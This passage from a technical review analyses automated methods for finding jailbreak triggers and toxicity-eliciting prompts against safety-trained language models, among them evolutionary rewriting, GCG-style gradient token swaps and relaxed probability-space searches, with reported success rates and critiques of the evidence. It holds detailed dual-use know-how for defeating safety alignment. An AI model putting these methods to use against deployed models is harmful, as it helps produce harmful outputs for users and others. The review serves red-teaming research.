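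The study ran six experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct that differed only in the pool of pieces. With a curated pool of 5,000 tokens, the search promoted 40 blocks and covered 53.3% of a category called token exploits, but with a pool of 5,000 random tokens it promoted none. The difference therefore came from which tokens were in the pool. The result is less impressive if the curated tokens were chosen because they were already known to disturb models, since the search would have received part of the answer in advance.

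Most of the promoted pieces were code and markup tokens, many of which EOGen's word filter would have excluded before the search began. A restriction that sounds harmless can therefore remove the most productive tokens. Whether the filter hurt EOGen is unclear, because the two studies have different targets and models.

A search can also evolve edits instead of text. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) represents each candidate as a short sequence of integers, which a grammar expands into a list of edits to a handwritten prompt. An edit might delete, move, duplicate or paraphrase a word, phrase or sentence. The grammar guarantees that every list of edits can run, but the resulting prompt may still be bad.

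The prompt "Name one colour. Answer in one word." has seven words and two sentences. Counting from zero, an edit that removes word 5 deletes the second "one". If a mutation changes the edit's level from word to sentence, there is no sentence 5, so the program divides 5 by the number of sentences and uses the remainder, 1. The edit then deletes "Answer in one word." The encoding has poor locality, because a single change to the code makes the edit delete half the prompt instead of one word. It is also redundant, because 12 divided by seven leaves 5, so removing word 12 has the same effect as removing word 5.

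Hazman and colleagues tested this on ordinary tasks, such as biomedical questions and hate-speech classification, rather than red-teaming. The evolved prompts beat the handwritten ones in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model, with an average relative gain of 44%. They then took the best candidate and varied one index number at a time, which changes where an edit applies but not what it does. This improved 11 of the 12 results and raised the average gain to 56%. Smaller moves thus helped once evolution had found a good starting point, which fits the argument that the best step size depends on the stage of the search.

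The final candidates contained about 35 edits on average, of which 36% applied to words, 43% to phrases and 21% to sentences. No level accounted for most of the edits, even though the search could use any mix of the three. These shares alone don't show that selection favoured phrases, because the grammar may produce more phrase edits even without selection.

Three rival methods did much worse, with average changes of +5%, −12% and −42%. Two of them had a language model rewrite prompts and the third searched for tokens to add. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit being edited, because the methods also differ in their search rules and two of them ran on smaller budgets than their developers recommend. In one failure, the rewriting model copied a question from a training example into the instructions, and the model being tested then tried to answer that question every time.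 In another, it replaced the permitted answer labels with invalid ones. When Hazman and colleagues gave this second method a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 3 to 9 billion, it improved the prompts on three of the four tasks. How well rewriting works therefore depends heavily on the model doing it.

### Rewriting by a language model

Language models first became a common tool for rewriting candidates in the evolution of computer code. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) describes an algorithm that stores code as text and can use a language model for every step, from writing the first population to picking parents and choosing the final answer. A search for prompts that works this way needs no grammar or list of pieces, because it stores each candidate as text and the language model writes the variations.

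*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) uses two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a writer that edits prompts and a target that answers them. Google's Perspective API scores the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1, and this score serves as the fitness. The search starts from 100 harmful questions and runs for 50 generations.

The writer has twelve operators, ranging from replacing a word to rewriting the whole prompt. Because they all work within the same search, ToxSearch offers some of the best evidence on how the size of a move affects the search. A child enters the elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far. The table shows results for seven of the operators, averaged over ten runs. The last column leaves out duplicates and unusable outputs, such as refusals by the writer.

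| Operator | Unusable output | Children entering the elite | The same, usable new children only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Change the style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Fuse two prompts | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Join similar sentences from two prompts | 0% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
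| Rewrite with the ten best prompts as examples | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word-level edits work best on a fixed budget. In the third column, synonyms do about twice as well as paraphrases. But much of this gap arises because the safety-trained model that writes the paraphrases often refuses or fails to follow the instruction. Among usable new children, the gap shrinks to 7.0% for synonyms against 5.1% for paraphrases. With a model that refused less often, paraphrases might well do better than synonyms.

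The statistical tests also give much stronger evidence that operators differ in wasted effort than that some make better prompts. Of the 66 possible pairs of operators, 34 differed significantly in how often the output was unusable, but only one differed significantly in how often children entered the elite. That pair was word replacement by masking, in which the writer fills in a blanked-out word, and joining similar sentences. With ten runs and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the tests could have missed real differences.

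The two operators at the bottom of the table show that success depends on more than the size of the edit. Joining sentences never produces unusable output, but judging from its two success rates, about three-quarters of its children were duplicates. As with token IDs, crossover can only rearrange what the population already contains. The last operator rewrites the whole prompt and has the highest success rate, but it also shows the writer the ten best prompts found so far. This extra information may explain its advantage, since paraphrasing also rewrites the whole prompt, but without those examples, and does far worse.

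Later work by the same researchers kept the rewriting but changed the search rule. An early version of ToxSearch with a fixed-size population had quickly converged on one topic and failed to find toxic replies. Speciation is meant to prevent this by grouping similar prompts into species and choosing parents species by species, so that one successful family can't take over the population. In Shelar and Desell (2026), *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, the peak toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, but the researchers ran each version only five times and call the results preliminary. The gain was also confined to the most extreme prompts, as the 95th percentile of all scores was 0.30 with species and 0.31 without.

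A larger comparison, Shelar and Desell (2026), *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, gave every version 2,000 evaluations and ten runs. It used a different scoring service, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The median fitness of the 50 best prompts was between 0.63 and 0.80 in the four versions with species, and 0.60 without species. Every version used the same writer, starting prompts and budget, so this is better evidence about the effect of the search rule than most of the studies above provide about the effect of the unit.

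Separate species may not have caused the gain. One of the two versions that reached 0.80 had a median of two species per run and put almost all its grouped prompts into a single species, so it can hardly have benefited from keeping families of prompts apart. The versions also differ in which prompts they keep and which can become parents, and either difference could explain the gain.

The four versions also differ in how they measure similarity. Two compare sentence embeddings, and the other two use a model that judges whether one prompt implies the other. This choice determines which prompts count as neighbours for grouping, but not how prompts are stored or edited. It strongly affected which species formed, but the intervals for the differences in fitness between grouping methods include zero.

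### The case for larger units

Larger, meaningful units have two apparent advantages over single tokens: the children stay readable, and there are far fewer combinations to search.

Readability helps a tester understand a prompt and fix a whole class of similar weaknesses. Lapid and colleagues point out that a filter could detect their triggers, because the tokens make no linguistic sense. A tester who wants to know what would get past such a filter needs natural text. Readable prompts are also easy to try on other models. When Shelar and Desell gave 437 elite prompts to six other models, average toxicity fell by 30–54% but didn't disappear.

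A smaller space helps only if a larger share of its triggers work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible triggers work. A restriction that leaves 1,000 triggers, of which five work, makes the space ten times smaller but halves the share that work, so random sampling would need about twice as many attempts to find one. The compositional study illustrates this, since one of its two equally sized pools yielded 40 promoted blocks and the other none. Open Sesame does too, since its 20-token and 60-token triggers differed in success by less than two percentage points, even though far more 60-token triggers are possible.

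The main objection to language-model rewriting is that a writer rarely produces text unlike its training data. In principle, a model that samples its words can produce almost any text. In practice, what matters is the probability *q* that a rewrite produces a particular child. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance of seeing that child at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

With 2,000 attempts, a child with *q* = 0.01 is almost certain to appear. A random token swap with *q* = 1/640,000 has a 0.3% chance of appearing, and a strange string of code tokens with *q* = 10⁻⁹ under the writer has a chance of two in a million. A writer thus makes natural rewrites far easier to find than random swaps would, and unnatural ones far harder. GCG's garbled triggers and the code tokens found by *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* show that some effective inputs are unnatural, so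 a search that finds no readable trigger is weak evidence that a model has no unreadable ones.

The writer's habits can also narrow a search among natural prompts. In the speciation study with equal budgets, the best prompts in every version became more alike as the search went on. In the version that placed nearly all prompts in one species, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the highest score band descended from a single starting question. The prompts inspected from one run were mostly paraphrases of two starting questions.

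One response is to choose an even larger unit. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* evolves attack strategies rather than tokens, and sorts them into a grid by type of strategy and method of encoding the text. It keeps the best example in each cell, so a strong strategy can't replace one in another cell. The search found different weaknesses in different models, such as GPT-4o-mini's vulnerability to hypothetical scenarios and to requests spread over several turns. But the grid only preserves differences that its designer thought to include, so two prompts with the same strategy type and encoding compete for one cell even if they work for different reasons.

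None of these studies isolates the effect of the unit being evolved, and studies that use different units usually start from different material too. Lapid and colleagues start from random tokens, whereas ToxSearch starts from complete questions that already ask for something harmful.

A random token swap takes almost no compute, but a rewrite requires a call to the writer. In the study with equal budgets, a typical run of 2,000 evaluations with species took 18 to 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or more than half a minute per prompt. If a call to the writer takes as much compute as a call to the target, producing and testing a rewritten candidate takes twice as much as producing and testing one made by a random swap. Rewriting is then worth using only if it produces improvements at least twice as often.

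## Choosing token swaps by gradient

A tester with white-box access can use gradients to choose which token swaps to test, instead of choosing them at random. The search still stores a list of token IDs and replaces one of them at each move, so the encoding and the neighbourhood are the same as in a search with random swaps.

### The first-order estimate

The model works with embeddings, so the loss depends on the vector *e* at each position of the trigger. The gradient *g* gives the slope of the loss at that vector. If the slope stayed the same all the way from the old token's embedding *e* to the new token's embedding *e′*, the loss would change by

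$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

To compute this first-order estimate, the program multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching difference between the two embeddings and adds up the products.

In practice, most searches start from the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. An embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding matrix, so this gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, equal to the dot product of *g* and that token's embedding. The estimated change from a swap is the new token's entry minus the old token's. Suppose the current token in the toy vocabulary is *red* and *g* is (1, −1). The entries are 1 for *red*, −1 for *blue*, 0 for *green* and −2 for *stop*. The estimated changes are −2 for *blue*, −1 for *green* and −3 for *stop*, so *stop* looks like the best swap.

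One forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients give estimates for every single-token swap at every position. The method also passes the relabelling test, because renumbering the tokens only reorders the estimates.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to make a classifier miscategorize news articles by changing single characters. The program estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would raise the classifier's loss, then makes the change with the largest estimated rise, without computing the true loss of the alternatives. Computing every loss exactly would multiply the number of model runs by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet. To find several changes that work together, the program keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage, recomputes the gradients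 for each and adds up the estimates.

The program fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in a wrong category. Trusting the estimate probably worked because any of the three wrong categories counted as a success, whereas a trigger search usually targets one particular output.

To produce many altered texts quickly for adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues made all the top-ranked changes at once, using a single gradient. This ignores epistasis, because first-order estimates add up and so always predict an interaction *I* of zero between two changes.

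*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses triggers to find out what a model has already learned, without training it further. These triggers help the model complete tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The program picks one position in the trigger and uses the gradient estimate to shortlist *k* tokens. It then runs the model with each token and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most probable. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the shortlist on another, so a token that only suits the first batch is less likely to be chosen. On film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the resulting prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one.

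Embedding gradients and one-hot gradients rank token swaps the same way, because the one-hot gradient is the embedding gradient multiplied by each token's embedding. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on searching for tokens that models handle badly, therefore wrongly credits AutoPrompt's better predictions partly to its use of embedding gradients. AutoPrompt's actual change was to check several candidates by their true loss.

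GCG keeps this check and, like HotFlip, compares swaps at all positions. In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues, each step shortlists 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 swaps. The program draws 512 of these uniformly at random, regardless of their estimated effect on the loss. It then computes the loss for each and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, it evaluates 256,000 swaps.

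The benefit of comparing positions was even clearer on LLaMA-2 than on Vicuna. On LLaMA-2, AutoPrompt forced 3% of the exact target strings and GCG forced 57%. The gap was much smaller when any compliant reply counted, with AutoPrompt at 45% and GCG at 56% on LLaMA-2, and 95% and 99% on Vicuna. If only one of the 20 positions has a useful swap, a search that picks one position at random tries that position once every 20 steps on average. GCG uses about 26 of its 512 evaluations on it at every step.

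Duplicate swaps may also have widened the gap. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 evaluations per step and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. AutoPrompt tested swaps at only one position per step, so it had at most 256 different swaps to test, and at least half its evaluations would have been repeats.

### When the estimate ranks the worse swap first

Suppose each embedding is a single number *e*, the loss is (*e* − 1)², and the current token's embedding is 0. The loss is then 1 and its slope is −2.

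| New token's embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 |

A search that ranked tokens by the estimate would choose the token at 3, which quadruples the loss, over the token at 1, which reduces it to zero. For a step of length *d*, the true change is −2*d* + *d*², and the estimate leaves out the *d*². Doubling the step length doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the error. Ranking by the estimate therefore favours long steps, for which the estimate is least reliable.

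The gradient is accurate for small steps. An input made of 99% the old token and 1% the token at 3 has an embedding of 0.03, and its loss is lower by 0.059, very close to the predicted 0.06. But only a search over probabilities can store such a mixture. A real swap has to replace the whole token, and even though changing one token is the smallest possible edit, it can move the embedding a long way.

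*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same fault in terms of direction. The estimate is the product of the gradient's length, the step's length and the cosine of the angle between them. A token can therefore rank highly because it lies in the right direction or simply because it is far away. *TAO-Attack* proposes giving priority to direction. This can't help in the example above, where both tokens lie in the same direction and differ only in distance. *GlitchMiner* instead restricts the search to tokens in a local neighbourhood.

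### Faster-GCG and the distance penalty

If the estimate were accurate, a shortlist of one token would be enough, as *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) points out. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested its accuracy by running the search with a one-token trigger for 100 steps. Every ten steps, they took the 64 tokens with the best estimates and compared their predicted ranking with their ranking by true loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

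Their remedy adds a penalty for distance, so that the search ranks tokens by

$$g \cdot e' + \lambda \lVert e' - e \rVert$$

where lower is better and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 3, the two tokens in the example get scores of 1 and 3, so the better swap now ranks first. However, a token at 0.1 would get a score of 0.1 and beat both, although it would lower the loss by only 0.19. In this example, a penalty proportional to distance can only replace a preference for the longest step with one for the shortest. A penalty proportional to the square of the distance would give the right answer. Real embeddings have many dimensions and tokens lie in many directions, so the problem may be milder there.

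With *λ* = 10, the agreement rose from 0.044 to 0.285. Some of this rise may have little to do with the gradient. If most swaps raise the loss, a nearby token that barely changes the loss will rank well without lowering it. Li and colleagues don't report the agreement for a ranking by distance alone, which would show how much the gradient adds.

Faster-GCG also draws more often from the top of the shortlist and records tested triggers so that it never tests one twice (about 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats). The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B with 100 harmful requests. The success rate is an average of graded scores from two judge models.

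| Search | Evaluations per step | Mean loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64 | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 0.268 | 66.0% |
| GCG | 512 | 0.247 | 65.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 512 | 0.244 | 67.2% |

Faster-GCG did about as well with 64 evaluations per step as GCG did with 512, which is the basis for the claim that it is eight times as efficient. But when both used 512, they reached almost the same loss. Faster-GCG's better ranking of swaps therefore helped mainly when the search could check only a few.

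With 64 evaluations per step, the average success rate across five models rose from 65.8% to 69.5%. The paper's headline figure of 78.1% comes from a variant that also doubles the trigger to 40 tokens and places it before the request, so the extra gain is not evidence about the estimate.

Li and colleagues also removed each change in turn, again on Llama-2-7B with 64 evaluations per step. Without the distance penalty, the loss was 0.347, almost the same as GCG's 0.350. So drawing more often from the top of the shortlist barely helped when the plain gradient set the order, as expected from an agreement of 0.044. Without the record of tested triggers, the loss was 0.563, far worse than GCG. At the chosen setting, the top token at a position gets about 29% of that position's draws, compared with 3% in GCG, so the program probably kept returning to the same few swaps.

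In the printed algorithm, the plain gradient determines which tokens make the shortlist, and the penalty only reorders them. A useful nearby token that the gradient ranks too low can therefore never be chosen, and the penalty should have no effect if the program draws from the shortlist uniformly. Yet the loss was 0.309, clearly lower than GCG's, when uniform draws were combined with the penalty and the record of tested triggers. Either the program differs from the printed algorithm, or the improvement came from the record and from chance.

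### Predicting the gradient from a forward pass

An approximate gradient may be good enough if it only has to produce a shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running GCG without the backward pass. Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the hidden states at one layer, which are vectors the model computes between its layers while processing a trigger. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the choice of the final swap by true loss.

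For the training data, they ran ordinary GCG for 25 steps on each of 80 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. This gave 26 triggers per request, including the starting one. They added seven versions of each trigger, each with one token changed at random, for a total of 16,640 examples. They then tested the method on 320 other HarmBench requests, and on 100 requests from a similar set, JailbreakBench, with a predictor trained on separate examples. These searches also ran for 25 steps, with a shortlist of 64 tokens per position. The table shows the attack success rates.

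| Model and test set | One random trigger | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did at least as well as the true one in all four cases, though the confidence intervals overlap. On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, both searches succeeded about 5% of the time on HarmBench and never on JailbreakBench. The searches ran for only 25 steps, compared with 500 for Zou and colleagues, so these results don't show whether the predicted gradient would still match the true one in a long search.

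Skipping the backward pass let the program process 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second, a surprisingly large gain. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so skipping it should save less than 1% in a step with 512 evaluations. Ciosek and colleagues say only that they used the GCG program's default number of evaluations. The speed-up suggests that this number was much smaller than 512, or that the backward pass was slow for some other reason.

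The predictor also has to be trained on true gradients for each model and objective. In a related experiment, where Ciosek and colleagues changed the embeddings directly, the time saved exceeded the training time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. They don't report this number for GCG.

The predicted gradients in the same experiment were rough. Their cosine similarity to the true gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. On HarmBench, the less accurate of two predictors produced more successful attacks (20.7% against 12.6%). Ciosek and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions for GCG were, but if they were similarly rough, GCG needs only a loose indication of which tokens to test.

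### Information or a shortlist

The gradient may be useful for shortlisting tokens even if it ranks the shortlist poorly. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players score most, although it helps a great deal in becoming one. Faster-GCG found an agreement of 0.044 between the gradient's ranking and the true one, but it compared only the 64 tokens with the best estimates, a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. This is evidence that the gradient can't choose the best swap from the shortlist, but it doesn't show whether the shortlist is better than a random set of tokens. The measurement also used a one-token trigger, while GCG normally has 20 positions to choose from.

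*ADAPT* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the shortlist, from a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. One test took randomly sampled swaps that had lowered the loss and checked where the gradient estimate ranked them. If the estimate were useless, these swaps would be spread evenly through the ranking. The top group contained more than its share of them, but the spread was close to even in the middle. The gradient therefore helps identify which tokens to test, but a search that tests only the top group misses many useful swaps.

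The estimate also erred consistently, ranking certain common tokens too high and some tokens that lowered the loss too low. GCG can't correct this by drawing more swaps from the same shortlist, because a token that is consistently ranked too low may never get onto it. If the shortlist also included some random tokens, or tokens from another source, the search could find the ones the estimate misses.

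The results of Ciosek and colleagues don't show how much the shortlist contributes. Their random triggers did far worse than either version of GCG, but each trigger was a single draw with no search, so the gap combines the effect of the gradient with the effect of testing many swaps and keeping the best. Ciosek and colleagues note that this baseline isn't GCG with random proposals, because it doesn't select by true loss.

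A better control would replace the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and leave everything else alone. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) describes a search close to this. It goes through the positions in turn, tests a batch of random replacements at each and makes the one with the lowest true loss. This is much like AutoPrompt without the gradient. The paper presents it as a deliberately minimal baseline, on the reasoning that if even this search can produce a harmful behaviour, the behaviour must be easy to find. (PAL and RAL, two algorithms that also differ in their use of gradients, come up in the comparison under equal compute.)

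The gradient should help a tester more when useful swaps are rarer. Suppose one in 1,000 random swaps lowers the loss, while one in 500 swaps on the gradient's shortlist does. If a step tests 512 swaps, the chance of finding at least one that lowers the loss is 40% with random swaps and 64% with the shortlist. But if one in 100 random swaps lowers the loss, the chance is over 99% either way. The gradient should therefore matter most near the end of a search, when few swaps still help, and for testers who can test only a few swaps per step.

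## Searching over probabilities instead of tokens

The gradient predicts the effect of small changes well, but a token swap is a large change. A search can make small changes by storing a probability for every token at every position and adjusting these probabilities. The model then receives a weighted mix of token embeddings at each position, and the search has to turn the mixes into real tokens before anyone can use the trigger.

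### The simplex and the discretization gap

For each position, the search stores a vector *p* with one entry per vocabulary token. No entry can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With three tokens it is a triangle: the corners are the one-hot vectors, and all other points are mixes. The model receives

$$e(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j\, e_j$$

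where *e_j* is the embedding of token *j* and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Allowing points between the corners is a relaxation of the choice among tokens. It takes a lot of numbers: 640,000 for a 20-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000.

The simplest decoding map, rounding, picks the most probable token at each position. The discretization gap is the resulting rise in loss:

$$\text{gap} = \mathcal{L}(D(P)) - \mathcal{L}(P)$$

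Here *P* is the whole table of probabilities and *D(P)* is the rounded trigger.

Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is *e*², where *e* is the embedding. An equal mix of the two has an embedding of 0 and a loss of 0, the lowest possible. Either real token has a loss of 1, so the gap between the best mix and the best token is 1. The best mix also doesn't indicate which token to choose, because it weights them equally.

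A third token with an embedding of 0.3 would have a loss of only 0.09, which makes it the best real choice. But the slope of the loss is zero at the equal mix of the first two tokens, so a search that reaches this mix stops there. Rounding the mix to a single token then gives a loss of 1.

The search could instead minimise the average loss of tokens drawn at random from *p*. With the original two tokens, this average is 1 for every *p*, so the false solution disappears. However, a random draw of real tokens has no gradient.

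### Adding noise to imitate real tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, get around this with a smooth imitation of a random draw. Their method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack or GBDA, stores an unrestricted number *θ_j*, a logit, for every token at every position. To produce a mix, it computes

$$\tilde{p}_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

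where the *g* are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution and *T* is the temperature. Without the noise, and with *T* = 1, this is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, but it can come close. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses the same encoding without noise, gives one token a logit of 20 and the other 30,521 tokens a logit of 0. The first token then has a probability of 0.99994.

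The noise makes each draw favor different tokens, and a low temperature concentrates the draw on a single one. In the two-token example with equal logits, a very high temperature keeps every draw near the equal mix, so the loss is near 0. At *T* = 1, the weight on a token is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average loss is one third. As *T* approaches 0, the average loss approaches 1, which is the loss for real tokens.

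GBDA updates the logits by gradient descent, using ten noisy draws per step. It samples real tokens only after the last step, drawing up to 100 texts and stopping at the first one that fools the model. Guo and colleagues warn that some samples may fail even if the search has minimised its loss.

One reason GBDA fails is that it samples each position independently. In the earlier example of epistasis, only *red red* and *blue blue* were good triggers. If the table gives both words equal probability at both positions, half the samples are bad. No table can produce both good triggers without sometimes producing bad ones.

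Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on text classifiers. It reduced a BERT model's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy in most of the other tests also fell below 10%. But as with HotFlip, any wrong category counted as a success, and the search could try many samples. Even if only 3% of samples had worked, 95% of searches would have succeeded within 100 draws. These results are therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap.

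One clear advantage of storing a distribution is that the program can draw new candidates without further optimization. Guo and colleagues optimized tables on a GPT-2 classifier and tried up to 1,000 samples from them on BERT, which reduced BERT's accuracy on the news articles to 8.8%.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) introduces Soft-GCG, which stores and updates logits in the same way but lowers the temperature during the search. After the last step, it rounds instead of sampling, so the whole search produces only one real trigger. The tester can use this trigger directly or refine it with GCG.

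On Llama-2-7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher success rate. This is good evidence that Soft-GCG is faster but weak evidence that its triggers work, because Cakar and colleagues counted every reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, requests without any trigger scored 39% by this rule. GCG's triggers scored 76%, but 0% according to two judge models.

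The same problem affects the results on Google's Gemma 3 models. The success rate was 100% on the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, but its replies had become incoherent. The rate was 58% with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suspect that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, since a 20-token trigger has over 5 million logits. The vocabulary can't explain why the success rate falls as the models get larger, because it is the same for all of them.

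### Projecting back onto the simplex

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) stores the probabilities themselves instead of logits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an ordinary gradient step, which usually leads off the simplex, and then moves to the nearest point on it. If the step gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the projection subtracts 0.15 from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). Unlike softmax, this projection can set a token's probability to exactly zero.

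A second projection limits how widely the probability can be spread. It caps the Gini index, 1 − Σ*p_j*², which is 0 for a single token, 0.5 for an equal mix of two and 0.9 for an equal mix of ten. In the two-token example, a cap of 0.32 rules out the equal mix. The best mixes allowed are 80:20 splits, which have a loss of 0.36, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.64.

PGD also adjusts a weight for each position, which lets it add or remove tokens gradually. After every step, it rounds the table to real tokens, computes their loss and records the best trigger so far. If it makes no progress for a while, it restarts from that trigger.

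Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GBDA and GCG on Vicuna-7B. They used 100 prompts and judged the responses with Zou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases.

| Method | Steps per second | Success rate at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.2 | 87% |
| GCG | 0.3 | 83% |
| GBDA | 29.3 | 40% |

PGD and GBDA ran at almost the same speed, so speed can't explain the gap of 47 percentage points between them. Careless tuning of GBDA can't explain it either, since Geisler and colleagues tried 256 random settings for GBDA, half of them with an annealing schedule, and 128 for PGD. The tests with annealing make it less likely that GBDA lacks only annealing, which the results for Soft-GCG might suggest.

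PGD and GCG differ by only four prompts in 100, which could easily be chance. Geisler and colleagues' main claim is that PGD matches GCG in as little as a tenth of the time. But they ran PGD on 25 prompts at once and divided the total time by 25, so sixty seconds per prompt means 25 minutes for the whole batch. Someone with a single prompt might see a much smaller speedup.

"Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent" attributes most of PGD's gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation, based on a test that removed the other features. The mean loss was 0.078 with the full method, 0.085 without the limit on the Gini index, and 0.092 without either the limit or the variable length. Since the standard errors are about 0.01, neither feature clearly helped. This is surprising because the abstract credits PGD's success to careful control of the relaxation error.

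The simplex projection may provide most of that control by itself. In one example, the projection and the Gini limit together reduced the number of tokens with non-zero probability from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation, because PGD also differs from GBDA in adding no noise and in restarting from its best trigger.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, give a reason why storing logits might be worse. The gradient for a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability:

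$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k \Big( G_k - \sum_j p_j G_j \Big)$$

where *G_k* is the gradient with respect to the probability of token *k*. If two tokens look equally promising but one has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.0001, the second token's logit gets a gradient a thousand times smaller. A token that falls to a very low probability early on can hardly recover, even if later changes elsewhere in the trigger make it useful. With projection, a token at zero can return as easily as any other.

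### Keeping fewer tokens as the target gets closer

The method of Hu and colleagues, known as ADC, also stores probabilities and takes gradient steps. It then keeps only the *S* most probable tokens at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The number it keeps depends on how many target tokens the model currently gets wrong:

$$S = \exp(\text{number of wrong target tokens})$$

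With five wrong tokens, *S* is about 148, and with one it is about 2.7. Once every target token is right, *S* is 1, so each position holds a single real token and the gap is zero. If *S* is not a whole number, the program keeps different numbers of tokens at different positions. For example, when *S* = 1.2 and the trigger has 20 positions, four keep two tokens and the other 16 keep one. (The formula can't actually produce 1.2, but the paper elsewhere uses the loss instead of the number of errors as the exponent, which can.)

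ADC rounds the probabilities to tokens after every step and stops as soon as the resulting trigger succeeds. To test the adaptive rule, Hu and colleagues also ran the search on 520 harmful requests with fixed values of *S*. The table shows the success rates, scored by a classifier trained to judge whether a reply complies.

| Tokens kept per position | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
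| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Keeping one token eliminates the gap but gives up most of the benefit of the relaxation, so a smaller gap isn't always better. A good setting for one model can also be useless for another. Keeping three tokens works almost perfectly on Vicuna and never on Llama-2.

With a slightly smaller compute budget than GCG, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of the requests on Llama-2, compared with 53.8% for GCG. The comparison is less one-sided when the model has to produce an exact string, as the table shows for 574 strings. ADC+, a version of ADC, runs fewer relaxed searches and, if none succeeds, gives the best trigger to GCG for 100 steps.

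| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On Llama-2, plain ADC did worse than GCG, but combining them did far better than either. Hu and colleagues added a GCG stage after ADC because ADC progresses slowly once the loss is low. GCG alone ran for up to 500 steps, so 100 steps starting from a trigger found by ADC seem to be more effective than 500 from an ordinary start.

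Cakar and colleagues found that Soft-GCG did not need a final stage of GCG. The different measures of success may explain the disagreement. Avoiding a refusal phrase is much easier than forcing an exact string, and a small remaining gap affects it less.

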